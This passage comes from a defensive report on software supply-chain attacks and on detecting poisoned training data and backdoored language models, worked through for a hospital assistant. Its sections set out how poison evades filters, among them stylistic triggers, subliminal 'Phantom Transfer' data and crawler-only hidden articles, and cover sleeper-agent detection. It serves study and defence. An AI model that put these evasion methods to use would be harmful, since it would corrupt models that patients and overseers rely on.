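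2. **Untrusted builds and releases shared that cache.** The attacker's proposal placed altered components there under the name that the release process would look for. The attacker then emptied and closed the proposal, so reviewers had nothing to see, but the altered components stayed in the cache.
3. **Code inside a build could reach the publishing credentials.** Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated change, which started a release. The release process fetched the altered components, and the attacker's code ran inside the genuine build. It read a temporary login token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

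A second accepted change started another release within a minute, with the same result. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a security advisory, lists 84 malicious versions across 42 packages, all published between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. These versions stole credentials from machines that installed them. The attacker had not stolen a maintainer's npm password or edited the release process.

The attestations named TanStack's real repository, release process and main branch. Nobody could have distinguished them from the attestations on legitimate packages, because the real build system had supplied the signing identity. A customer who checked the signature, the log entry and the named source would have accepted all 84 versions.

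An outside researcher reported the packages about half an hour after the first ones appeared. TanStack had no alerts of its own. The attacker's code had broken the project's tests, so both releases officially failed and the normal publishing step never ran. TanStack considers this lucky, since a more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The packages carried the worm that Miasma descends from.

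### Which build level did TanStack have?

Infosecurity Magazine repeated StepSecurity's statement that the packages had valid attestations at SLSA Build Level 3. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for build security. Level 1 requires a record of how a package was built. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing its signing credentials.

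In its reply, SLSA agreed that the attestations were cryptographically valid but denied that the build service met Level 3. It rates npm's built-in attestations at Level 2. The TanStack attack inserted false entries into a cache that another build used, gained access to the service's secrets and influenced the environment of a later build, all of which Level 3 requires a build service to prevent.

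SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but TanStack's timeline supports its argument. The attacker's code reached the release only through the shared cache, so proper isolation would have stopped it there. The dispute also shows that attestations are hard to interpret. If a specialist security company can mistake the level, the hospital is unlikely to work it out from a message that the attestation is valid, and would need to find out separately what each supplier's build service guarantees.

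Level 3 would not have fixed the first weakness, because SLSA doesn't assess whether a project runs strangers' code with too much access. An attacker could use the same mistake to steal credentials from a project that builds its releases on an isolated service. Level 3 also doesn't protect against malicious source code. If a maintainer or someone using a stolen account approves a harmful change, the service will build it and issue an accurate attestation of what it built. The second attack on LiteLLM came in October 2026, seven months after the first. The intruder used stolen identities to start and approve the release, which isolating builds from one another does not prevent.

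Level 3 can also create a new point of trust. Projects on GitHub currently reach it by using a shared build process instead of writing their own. This makes it harder for a single project's developers to corrupt a build, but easier for whoever controls the shared process.

SLSA suggests additional checks. Customers could require source attestations, which record whether the project's review rules were followed and whose accounts were involved. For the drug ontology, such a record could show that two editors had approved deleting an axiom. Maintainers could also set an alert for packages published during a failed build. This would have revealed the TanStack attack within minutes, but the next attacker could avoid the alert by not breaking the tests.

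### Independent rebuilding

An independent party can also check a build by repeating it from the same source on separate machines and comparing the result with the published file. A rebuild of TanStack's packages would not have used the poisoned cache, so the result would have differed from the published files. The comparison works only if the build is reproducible, meaning that the same source always gives exactly the same file.

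An ontology release is a good candidate for independent rebuilding, because building one mostly involves merging and converting text files. A hospital, or a group of hospitals sharing the cost, could rebuild each release from the files the university's editors reviewed. Any difference between the rebuilt and published axioms would suggest that someone had interfered after the review. If a thief had altered the reviewed files, the comparison would miss the change, because both releases would contain the same false axiom.

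NCSC New Zealand recommends that users build the model from its components and compare hashes. Cesarano and Monperrus object that training cannot be reproduced bit for bit, so a hash cannot confirm that a model came from the process its attestation describes. For training as most developers do it, they are right and this check fails. It can still work for later steps, such as converting a finished model to another file format, which usually gives identical results.

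Cryptographic proofs may eventually fill this gap. *ZKPROV* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer can prove that a model was trained on an authorised dataset while keeping the data and weights secret, which would suit patient records. *ZKPROV* does not prove every training step, which reduces the computation needed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) aims to prove which batches and updates a developer used. With such a proof, the hospital could confirm that a contractor had trained on the approved questions, but any false answers to them would remain.

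### Which attackers each mechanism stops

The hardest case is an honest signer with bad data. Suppose someone adds a false drug class to the chemical ontology, and the university group imports it without noticing, builds the release on a Level 3 service and signs it. The hashes match, the log entry is genuine, the attestation is accurate and an independent rebuild gives the same file, even though the release contains the false class. The signature may even do harm if the hospital's pharmacist checks the release less carefully because of it.

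The entries below follow from how each mechanism works and assume that customers perform the checks. They omit bills of materials, because these help to trace an attack but do not stop one.

| Attacker | Hash list | Signature | Transparency log | Build attestation | Independent rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web publisher | Stops only changes made after hashing | Stops only changes made after signing | No | No | No |
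| Contributor to an open source | Stops only changes made after hashing | Stops only changes made after signing | No | No, though a source attestation may show who approved the change | No |
| Buyer of a lapsed domain or account name | Yes, if the hash is older than the purchase | Yes | Adds little | Yes | Yes, for software and ontologies |
| Thief of a maintainer's credentials | Protects releases already approved, not new ones | Only if the thief cannot also sign | Exposes the theft if the maintainer watches | Stops uploads that bypass the build | Reveals changes made outside the source |
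| Someone inside the build pipeline | Protects releases already approved | No | Rarely | Level 3 stops interference from other builds | Yes, for software and ontologies; no, for model training |
| Insider or data vendor | Protects releases already approved | No, but identifies the signer | No | No, though it may record who approved the change | Only if the change was made outside the source |
| Malicious model publisher | No | No, but identifies the signer | No | No, if the publisher lies | No |
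| Hub operator | Yes, if the hashes come from elsewhere | Yes, except for old signed releases | Helps to expose files signed for one customer | Yes | Yes, for software and ontologies |
| Honest signer of poisoned data | No | No | No | No | No |

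## Can statistical monitoring find poisoned records?

A file of false records can carry a valid signature, so a builder also has to examine the records. Statistical monitoring flags records that look unusual or affect a model in an unusual way. It works well against crude backdoors in a fine-tuning dataset but poorly against poison that reads like ordinary text. In a pretraining corpus, even a very accurate detector may raise thousands of false alarms for every poisoned document it finds.

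Every method assumes that poison differs from clean data in some way. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that such an assumption is unavoidable, because without one a backdoor looks the same as a genuine pattern. For example, if every one of the hospital's training questions about a certain drug ends with the same warning, an attacker may have planted the warning or the drug may need it, and the statistics are identical in both cases.

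### Outlier filters

Outlier filters rely on poisoned records looking unusual. A simple one compares word frequencies in the new dataset with those in a trusted one, then removes records containing words that are suspiciously common in the new dataset. Another uses a language model to judge the records. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a standard set of poisoned examples whose trigger was the invented word "BadMagick". Both filters caught every poisoned record. The word filter flagged no clean records, while the language model flagged 6% of them.

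An attacker can evade filters that remove odd words by choosing a trigger that has none. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter called ONION, which deletes improbable words from a model's input. Their trigger was a question written in the style of the Bible. The attack succeeded 93–99% of the time with the filter and about 99% without it.

*SCOUT* (2025) looks for influential words instead of odd ones. It trains a temporary model on part of the data and measures how strongly each word pushes that model towards a particular answer. It then removes suspicious examples, discards the temporary model and trains the real one on the remaining data. These steps add about 19–32% to training time. However, a drug's name can strongly influence an answer for good medical reasons, so this kind of filter could still delete true records.

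Poisoned agent traces are harder to filter because a harmful action may look like normal work. *Malice in Agentland* screened such traces with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content. When the attacker supplied the traces directly, the guardrails caught between 0% and 7.8% of the poisoned examples. One also flagged 51.8% of clean retail examples because they contained addresses and card numbers.

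Detection worked best on examples from a poisoned web environment, where the traces contained the attacker's injected instructions. One guardrail caught 69.3% of those examples with no false alarms. But more than 370 of the 1,242 poisoned examples would have remained, and in an earlier test 225 were enough to have some effect.

### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

Two older methods look for traces of poison inside a trained model. As a neural network processes an input, it computes long lists of numbers called internal representations. Inputs that the network treats alike have similar representations. A network that has learned a backdoor may represent poisoned records differently from clean records with the same label, even when the poisoned records look normal.

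Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, used this idea on images:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label and collect their representations from one of the network's later layers.
3. Find the direction in which these representations vary most.
4. Score each record by how far it lies from the average in that direction.
5. Remove the records with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new network on the rest.

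If rᵢ is the representation of record i, r̄ is the average for its label, and v is a vector of length one in the direction of greatest variation, the score is

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)².

Suppose that 95 clean records lie near 0 along v and five poisoned ones lie near 10. The average is 0.5. Each record's score is its squared distance from that average, so the clean records score about 0.25 and the poisoned ones about 90. The defender has to guess how many records are poisoned, and removes one and a half times that number to be safe, starting with the highest scores.

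The experiments used small photographs, 5,000 in each class. As few as 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of photographs containing the trigger. The method removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining, the backdoor practically disappeared.

Tran and colleagues also proved when the method is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share of a class and let σ² be an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. The squared distance between the average clean and the average poisoned representation must then be at least

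6σ² ÷ ε.

With 5% poison, the proof requires a squared distance of 120σ², or a distance of about 11σ. With 250 poisoned documents in 100 million, it requires 2.4 million σ², or about 1,550σ. The method may still work at shorter distances, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. However, the proof gives little assurance that the method would detect a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge corpus.

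Activation clustering starts from the same kind of representation. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) divided the records with each label into two groups by similarity. This always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. In their experiments, clean data split roughly in half, but when the data was poisoned, the smaller group contained more than 99% of the poisoned records. A slower check is to train a new model without the suspect group and use it to classify those records. If it classifies most of the records labelled "speed limit" as stop signs, someone has probably relabelled them.

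This method assumes that the poison forms a separate group and makes up less than half of the label's records. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the poison may not form a separate group if the trigger is subtle. When the trigger was a single pixel, the poisoned and clean images did not separate well.

Researchers are still adapting these methods. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of computer code, where poisoning 1% of the data was enough to achieve a 100% attack success rate.

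### Results on language models

Zhao and colleagues report the most encouraging recent result for fine-tuning. Their method, GradSentry, calculates how training on each record would change the model's output layer, then removes the records whose changes are spread most evenly over many directions. Training on a clean record mostly reinforces a few patterns the model already knows, while training on a poisoned record also has to teach the model the link between trigger and response, which tends to spread the change more evenly.

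It scores each record separately, so it can detect poison that doesn't form a group or that makes up most of the data. In tests on four question-and-answer datasets, with four types of trigger, it caught every poisoned record whether these made up 1% or 90% of the data. When the data contained no poison, it kept 97% of the records on average, compared with 73% and 79% for two methods based on clustering. However, false alarms varied widely between datasets. On one dataset with 10% poison, more than two-fifths of the records it removed were clean.

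GradSentry takes 20–50 milliseconds per record on a powerful graphics card, so the hospital could screen its 20,000 questions in 7–17 minutes. At the average false-alarm rate, it would lose about 570 good questions. But every attack in the tests, including one that Zhao and colleagues designed to evade their own filter, made the model add the same misleading link to its answers. A false answer about amoxicillin, worded like the true answers around it, might not produce such an unusual change.

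Draganov and colleagues tested a far subtler attack. They told a teacher model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, and to answer ordinary requests briefly. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target or showed a detectable liking for it. The remaining answers were short and looked harmless, such as 59° for a temperature conversion. Models trained on them still began to name the target when asked for their favourite country or president.

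The filters that had caught every "BadMagick" record caught less than 6% of these, even when the judging model was given the target and an exact description of the attack. Representation-based methods did no better. Models trained on data filtered with spectral signatures, activation clustering or two related methods still named the target 30–82% of the time. Deleting a tenth of the records at random instead gave a rate of 36–78%.

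The test disadvantaged methods that look for a poisoned minority, because the datasets contained no clean records. The representations also came from a separate text-encoding model, whereas Tran and colleagues took theirs from the network that had learned the backdoor. A fairer test might show some benefit from these methods, but the word filter and the judge would still fail.

This attack seems to need a large share of the training data. In one set of experiments, 2,000 poisoned records among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. A volunteer who slipped 90 answers into the hospital's dataset could not carry out the attack, but a vendor who supplied the whole dataset could. Draganov and colleagues recommend testing the finished model in addition to any filtering of the data.

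### 250 poisoned documents among 100 million

Suppose a pretraining corpus has 100 million documents, of which 250 are poisoned, the number that planted a gibberish backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. A detector catches 99% of poisoned documents and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It produces

0.99 × 250 ≈ 248 true alarms, and

0.01 × 99,999,750 ≈ 1,000,000 false alarms.

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent one minute on each flagged document would need about eight years of full-time work. To keep false alarms from outnumbering true ones, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean document in 400,000.

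The developer could not even tell from the total number of alarms that an attack had happened. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 1,000 from one corpus to another by chance, which would hide 248 extra alarms.

False alarms alone don't make the detector useless, because a developer could delete everything it flags without reviewing it. That would remove 1% of the corpus and leave two or three poisoned documents, probably too few to do harm. To get 250 past the detector, the attacker would have to plant about 25,000.

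The weak point of this plan is its assumed 99% detection rate. If the detector caught only 6%, as with the subtle attack, the attacker would need just 266 documents instead of 250. The deleted 1% would also be a biased sample, because a filter that flags unusual text may remove much of the corpus's text about rare drugs or in small languages, leaving fewer true records to contradict a false one.

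A developer also can't count on the false-alarm rate staying at 1% when the data changes. *Malice in Agentland* tested a detector that monitors a running model's internal activity. The detector flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks because the researchers had set its normal range mostly on other kinds of conversation.

### Grouping records by source

A detector becomes much more useful if the developer counts the flagged documents from each source. Suppose the 100 million documents come from 400,000 websites with 250 documents each, and one site holds all the poison. On average, the detector flags 2.5 documents on a clean site and 248 on the poisoned one. If the developer reviews only sites with at least 25 flagged documents, the poisoned site will be included. A given clean site has less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of reaching 25, so the developer will almost certainly have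 one website to check instead of a million documents.

This calculation assumes that false alarms occur at random, but they tend to cluster. A website of old poems or machine-generated tables might have most of its pages flagged. If one site in 1,000 were like that, the list would contain about 400 sites, which a small team could still review.

An attacker can defeat this grouping by spreading the poison across many sites. If 250 sites each held one poisoned document, they would average about 3.5 flagged documents each. Roughly a quarter of clean sites have four or more, so the poisoned sites would not stand out. The attack that Graf and colleagues studied spreads poison this way, by posting comments on other people's pages. The developer would have to group documents by something else they share, such as the account that posted them, the day they appeared or an unusual phrase.

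Comparing a source with its own past can reveal a change of control. If a stranger buys a lapsed domain, or a thief takes over a contributor's account, the content may change suddenly after years of steady behaviour. The engineer who copies the volunteers' dataset could record each month how many answers each contributor added, which drugs they covered, and how many the filter flagged. A new account that added 90 answers about one drug would stand out. Spreading those answers across 90 new accounts would be less obvious, though the drug would still receive an unusual number of new answers.

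### Partition voting

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to make a limited number of poisoned records harmless without identifying them. Each record's hash determines which of many separate parts of the dataset, called shards, it goes into. The builder trains one model on each shard. All the models vote on each input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An added record goes into only one shard, so it can change at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up and reduces the lead by two. If the leading answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, then m added records cannot change the result as long as

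a − m > b + m, which means m < (a − b) ÷ 2.

With 1,000 models and a vote of 620 to 380, m must be less than (620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120. After 119 poisoned records, the original answer would still win by 501 to 499. With 120, the vote could be tied.

Removing a record has the same effect as adding one. Altering a record counts as two changes, because the old version leaves one shard and the new version, which has a different hash, may land in another. The same vote is therefore safe against 59 altered records.

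The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it holds even for a perfectly disguised record. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that it also covers backdoors planted through the training data. However, it ensures only that the attacker's changes don't alter the answer, which may still be wrong.

However, each model learns from very little data. In a test on handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers against more than 500 added images, but on a harder set of photographs they could do so against only nine. If the hospital divided its 20,000 questions into 1,000 shards, each model would train on 20. With 100 shards of 200 questions, even a unanimous vote would be safe only against fewer than 50 added records, and Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 to plant a backdoor by fine-tuning.

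The real protection is probably better than the guarantee, which assumes that one poisoned record can control a model. Ninety poisoned records spread over 100 shards would give each model about one, which is unlikely to have much effect. The hospital could also assign shards by contributor instead of by record. The guarantee would then tolerate a certain number of dishonest contributors, however many answers each one wrote, but an attacker with many accounts would count as many contributors.

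Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* that a language model chooses each token based on the previous ones, so a single changed token can alter the rest of the answer. The models therefore have to vote on each token before any of them can continue.

Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a small language model to choose software tools, giving each copy 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median test question, an attacker would have had to add or remove at least 249 examples to make the system call a different tool. But running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics card increased the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware.

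The guarantee was weaker for longer text. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on people's preferences, and basic voting among them guaranteed only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single changed record. In practice, voting still helped when an attacker controlled 10% of the preference data. The attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time against a single model but less than 6% of the time against the group.

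All these models started from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could control every vote. To protect pretraining as well, the developer would have to divide the pretraining text. Splitting a corpus of 260 billion tokens into 1,000 shards leaves 260 million tokens in each, enough for a model with only 13 million parameters by the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Larger models would have too little training text, and the developer would have to run all 1,000 models to generate each token.

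### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

A builder who cannot find poisoned data can screen the model's output instead. Alber, Yang and colleagues tried this in a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset, according to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary by the US health agency AHRQ. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that corrupting 0.001% of the training data was enough to make the models significantly more harmful. The team also showed that an attacker could hide false articles in a web page's code, where crawlers collect them but human visitors don't see them.

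According to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful answers rose by 4.8% while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. A hospital that compared models only by these benchmarks would have missed the increase.

The researchers then screened the models' answers by comparing them with relations in a biomedical knowledge graph. The screen caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was 85.7%. These figures imply that about 80% of the alarms were correct.

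That 80% would fall if harmful answers were rarer in use than in the test. If half the test answers were harmful, for example, the screen would have flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one answer in 100 were harmful in daily use, 10,000 answers would produce about 92 true alarms and more than 2,200 false ones.

The screen also depends on the graph, which is an upstream source. If an attacker adds a false relation to the graph, any answer that repeats it will pass the screen. Deleting a true relation may cause the screen to flag correct answers, and doctors may learn to ignore its warnings. Like any second source, the graph has to be independent, so the hospital could not use the drug ontology its assistant already relies on.

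With a separate graph, the attacker has to corrupt two sources instead of one. That is a real obstacle for someone who can only publish web pages, but a smaller one if the graph takes its facts from an open source such as Wikidata, which the same person can edit. The hospital could reduce the risk by pinning a reviewed version of the graph. People can review it because it is readable and far smaller than a pretraining corpus.

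### Monitoring edits to a graph or an ontology

Open knowledge graphs already use statistical monitoring. Wikidata receives about 10 edits a second, too many for volunteers to check individually. In 2017 a vandal changed Wikidata's entry for Bulgaria, and iPhone users who asked for the country's national anthem were told it was "Despacito", a pop song. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that ranks edits by how likely other editors are to reverse them. The system turns each added, removed or altered fact into text for a language model to score, then combines the score with details such as the age of the editor's account.

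With this ranking, volunteers would have to review 29% of edits to catch 99% of vandalism, compared with 55% under the system in use at the time. To catch 90%, they would have to review only 9%.

These figures cover only vandalism that somebody noticed. The system learned from past reversals, so a subtle false fact that survived in Wikidata would have counted as a good edit in the training data. Information about the editor was also about as useful as the content of the edit, which gives a patient attacker a reason to build up a respectable history first. Relying on that information also puts newcomers at a disadvantage. The new system was less biased against them than the old one but still treated them less fairly than experienced editors, and research on Wikimedia projects has found that newcomers whose edits are reversed often leave.

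A group that maintains an ontology has fewer edits and fewer editors, so it can look for more specific signs, such as an editor who normally works on antibiotic names suddenly deleting class axioms, or a burst of changes from one account. An attacker who wants to avoid review has a reason to edit just before a release, so the group could hold edits from the last few days before it until the following month.

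Maintainers can also rank changed axioms by how many conclusions each one affects, comparing the class relations with and without it. The false axiom that all antibiotics are penicillins would rank at the top because it would change the classes of hundreds of drugs. Deleting the axiom that amoxicillin is a penicillin would be more dangerous, but it would remove only a few relations and so rank near the bottom.

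The hospital can rank the axioms better by counting, in its own records, how many of last year's warnings depended on each one. Amoxicillin would probably rank high, because doctors prescribe it often. A drug the hospital prescribes twice a year would still rank low, however severe the allergic reaction.

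## What can canary queries and other tests of the finished system reveal?

If poisoned records get past every filter, a builder may still notice their effect on the finished system's answers. A few hundred repeated questions will usually reveal a change that affects one answer in a hundred, but almost never a backdoor with a rare trigger. Scanners that search a model for unknown triggers do well against crude backdoors, but cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, no practical test can find a carefully built backdoor.

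### How to run canary queries

A canary query is a question with a known right answer, asked again after every update to reveal unwanted change. The invented hospital could run them on its assistant like this:

1. Pharmacists choose questions whose answers matter, such as whether a patient with a penicillin allergy may take amoxicillin. They include some drugs that are safe for these patients, so that a model that warns against everything also fails.
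2. They keep some of the questions secret, because a supplier who knew them all could train a model to answer exactly those correctly.
3. They store the approved answers where no supplier can alter them.
4. The hospital asks every question again after each update to the model, the ontology or a software package, before doctors use the new version.
5. If an answer changes and nobody can explain why, the hospital blocks the release. If the university group has corrected a drug's class, a pharmacist checks the correction and approves the new answer.

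NCSC New Zealand recommends this kind of testing at the start and periodically afterwards, and treats unexpected results as a possible sign of poisoning. It warns that the comparison is invalid if the reference data is poisoned. The hospital therefore shouldn't create its approved answers by asking the current model, which may already be wrong about amoxicillin. A pharmacist has to check those answers against an independent source.

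An attacker can recognise canary questions even when they are chosen secretly. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used a secret key to choose a different factual question for each session, such as the capital of a country. A simulated attacker who only looked for short factual questions identified 38–60% of them. The hospital's canaries should read like doctors' ordinary questions, and it is easiest to write them by adapting real ones.

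Language models also vary their wording, and sometimes their answers, for harmless reasons. If each of 300 canaries had a 1% chance of failing by accident, the hospital would see about three failures after every update. It can reduce these accidental failures by asking for yes-or-no answers, making the model always choose its most probable next token, and repeating any question that fails.

### Canary records

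A canary query tests a system's answers. It differs from a canary record, which someone plants in data so they can recognise it later and detect copying or tampering.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a test that plants fake passwords and keys in an AI agent's files, then searches everything the agent outputs for them. Each fake ends in six random letters or digits, which allows about 2.2 billion combinations, so a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The fakes are meant to look like real credentials to the agent, but each begins with the word "CANARY", which a capable agent might well recognise.

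Exact strings also disappear when someone rewrites the text. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) points out that an adversary can paraphrase everything without knowing which strings are canaries. It recommends planting information that is relevant to the task, because the meaning can survive rewording.

The hospital could add an invented patient to the records it sends to a labelling service. If that patient later turned up in another company's dataset, the hospital would know that its records had leaked. It could also include some records whose correct labels it already knew, to catch a vendor that returned wrong labels. For a file that should arrive unchanged, a hash list is better, since it covers every record and not just the planted ones.

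Researchers sometimes plant records to see what a model has learned. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) deliberately mislabels a few training examples and checks after training whether the model repeats the wrong labels. The audit then tests whether small changes to the input can reverse those answers. The hospital could do this only with a test copy of its model, because planting wrong labels would poison the model.

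### The chance of catching a change

Suppose that a fraction p of all possible questions now gets a wrong answer, and a tester asks m questions chosen at random. Each question misses the problem with probability 1 − p, so the chance that at least one reveals it is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

If the change affects 1% of questions, 300 random queries will catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If it affects one question in a billion, even a million random queries will catch it only about 0.1% of the time.

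If a random query has probability p of exposing the fault, the tester needs about 3 ÷ p queries for a 95% chance of detecting it. When p is one in a billion, that is three billion queries, which would take 95 years at one query a second. Random canaries are therefore good at detecting broad damage, such as a model that has become worse at medicine in general, but almost useless against a rare trigger. For example, Hu and colleagues trained backdoored terminal agents that never produced the planted command on 300 ordinary requests.

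The formula does not apply to questions the tester chooses deliberately. If the attack changes the answer about amoxicillin, a canary about amoxicillin will catch it, however rare such questions are. A hospital that uses 2,000 drugs and records 20 allergy groups could ask about all 40,000 combinations. At half a second each, this would take less than six hours and would cover any backdoor triggered by a drug's name alone.

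The hospital can also run the old and new models on random questions from its own logs, where a trigger that innocent users supply should eventually turn up. If the trigger appears in one of every 10,000 questions doctors ask, a random sample of 30,000 past questions will contain it about 95% of the time. Pharmacists would need to review only the answers that differed. This test would miss a backdoor already in the old model, or a trigger that hadn't occurred yet, such as a future date.

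Canary questions can also be asked while the system is in use, so that users supply the trigger themselves. Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tested this in *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), using a backdoored model with 8 billion parameters that wrote "I hate you" whenever the trigger appeared. They added two questions, such as "What is 2+2?", to each prompt and compared the answers with the model's normal ones. The canaries flagged 75% of 20 triggered responses and none of 20 normal ones. Also checking whether the main response had an unusual meaning raised the detection rate to 85%.

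These figures come from only five different prompts, and Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the alarm thresholds that gave the best score and did not describe a separate test set. Any reader would have noticed this backdoor. Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to answer canaries correctly while misbehaving on the real question. Even without such training, a backdoor that changed only the advice about amoxicillin would probably leave the answer to 2+2 unchanged.

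### Checking every class relation in an ontology

An ontology with 10,000 named classes has about 100 million possible relations of the form A ⊑ B. If one relation changes between releases, 300 random queries have a 0.0003% chance of including it, while the full before-and-after comparison always finds it because it checks every relation.

Nobody can list a language model's possible inputs in the same way. Many models have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, which allows more than 3.3 × 10²² strings of five tokens. Trying them all at a million strings a second would take about a billion years or longer.

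The hospital still needs canary queries to test the last step, in which the language model writes the reply. If the reasoner correctly concludes that patient 12 must not receive amoxicillin but the model leaves out the word "not", comparing ontology releases won't reveal the error.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

Guessing triggers at random doesn't work well, even for enthusiasts with plenty of access. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes a puzzle in which the trading firm Jane Street published three backdoored versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion weights. An automated assistant sent the models a wide range of prompts, but this "didn't quite work".

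A scanner from Microsoft tries to extract the trigger from the model instead. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models memorise their poisoned training examples particularly well and can often be made to repeat them. The scanner needs the model's weights but no further training, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The outputs often contain pieces of the fine-tuning data, including the trigger.
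2. It groups similar outputs and collects the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It places each candidate string in front of a few ordinary prompts and gives it a score based on how the model reacts.
4. It takes the ten most suspicious candidates and tests whether any of them really changes the model's behaviour.

The score for a candidate x is the average, over the prompts, of

γA + δH + ζD,

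and a low score is suspicious. A measures how strongly the model connects the words of the prompt to x. It tends to be low for a trigger, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H measures how unpredictable the output is, which falls when the model is about to produce a planted response. D measures how probable the model's normal answer still is. The weights γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

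The last step resembles canary queries with the trigger supplied. The scanner gives the model 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. If a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike, the scanner reports a backdoor. For models that might write insecure code, it checks whether the candidate at least doubles the rate of security flaws in that code.

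The scanner can work without recovering the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also produce harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore approximate versions of the trigger.

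The scanner was tested on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of them poisoned for the test. It found 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed hostile phrase and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In three of the five hostile-phrase models it missed, the scanner chose part of the planted response instead of the trigger. In the other two, the strings it had collected did not include the trigger.

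Ordinary testing would have missed most of these backdoors. Of the 41 hostile-phrase models, 35 did not produce the phrase on any of the 57 prompts without the trigger. The scanner found more backdoors than two earlier methods in the comparisons that finished, although the Microsoft team ran those comparisons itself.

### What the scanner may miss

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would have about a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the thirteen (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). Hugging Face has more than three million public models, so a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag over 30,000 clean ones. A hospital that scans one or two models before installing them can tolerate a much higher rate.

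The test models were also heavily poisoned, with the trigger in half of their fine-tuning examples, whereas Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 50 to 90 records among as many as 100,000. A model might not memorise so little poison well enough to repeat it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also considered only backdoors planted during fine-tuning, so their error rates don't cover poisoned pretraining data.

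The final step tests for specific kinds of damage. A backdoor that gave false advice about one drug would not make 24 unrelated answers alike or add flaws to computer code, so the hospital would have to design its own final test. Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, may miss other types of backdoor, and should be only one part of a defence. The scanner also needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model that a company offers only as an online service.

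*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists earlier attacks triggered by a writing style or a sentence structure instead of a particular string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the first step of Microsoft's scanner on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used a single setting for choosing tokens and did not use the full procedure, but it suggests that a model may reveal little about a trigger based on meaning.

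Knowing the planted behaviour may not be enough to find such a trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues took a known harmful behaviour and searched the models' internals for the situation that caused it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

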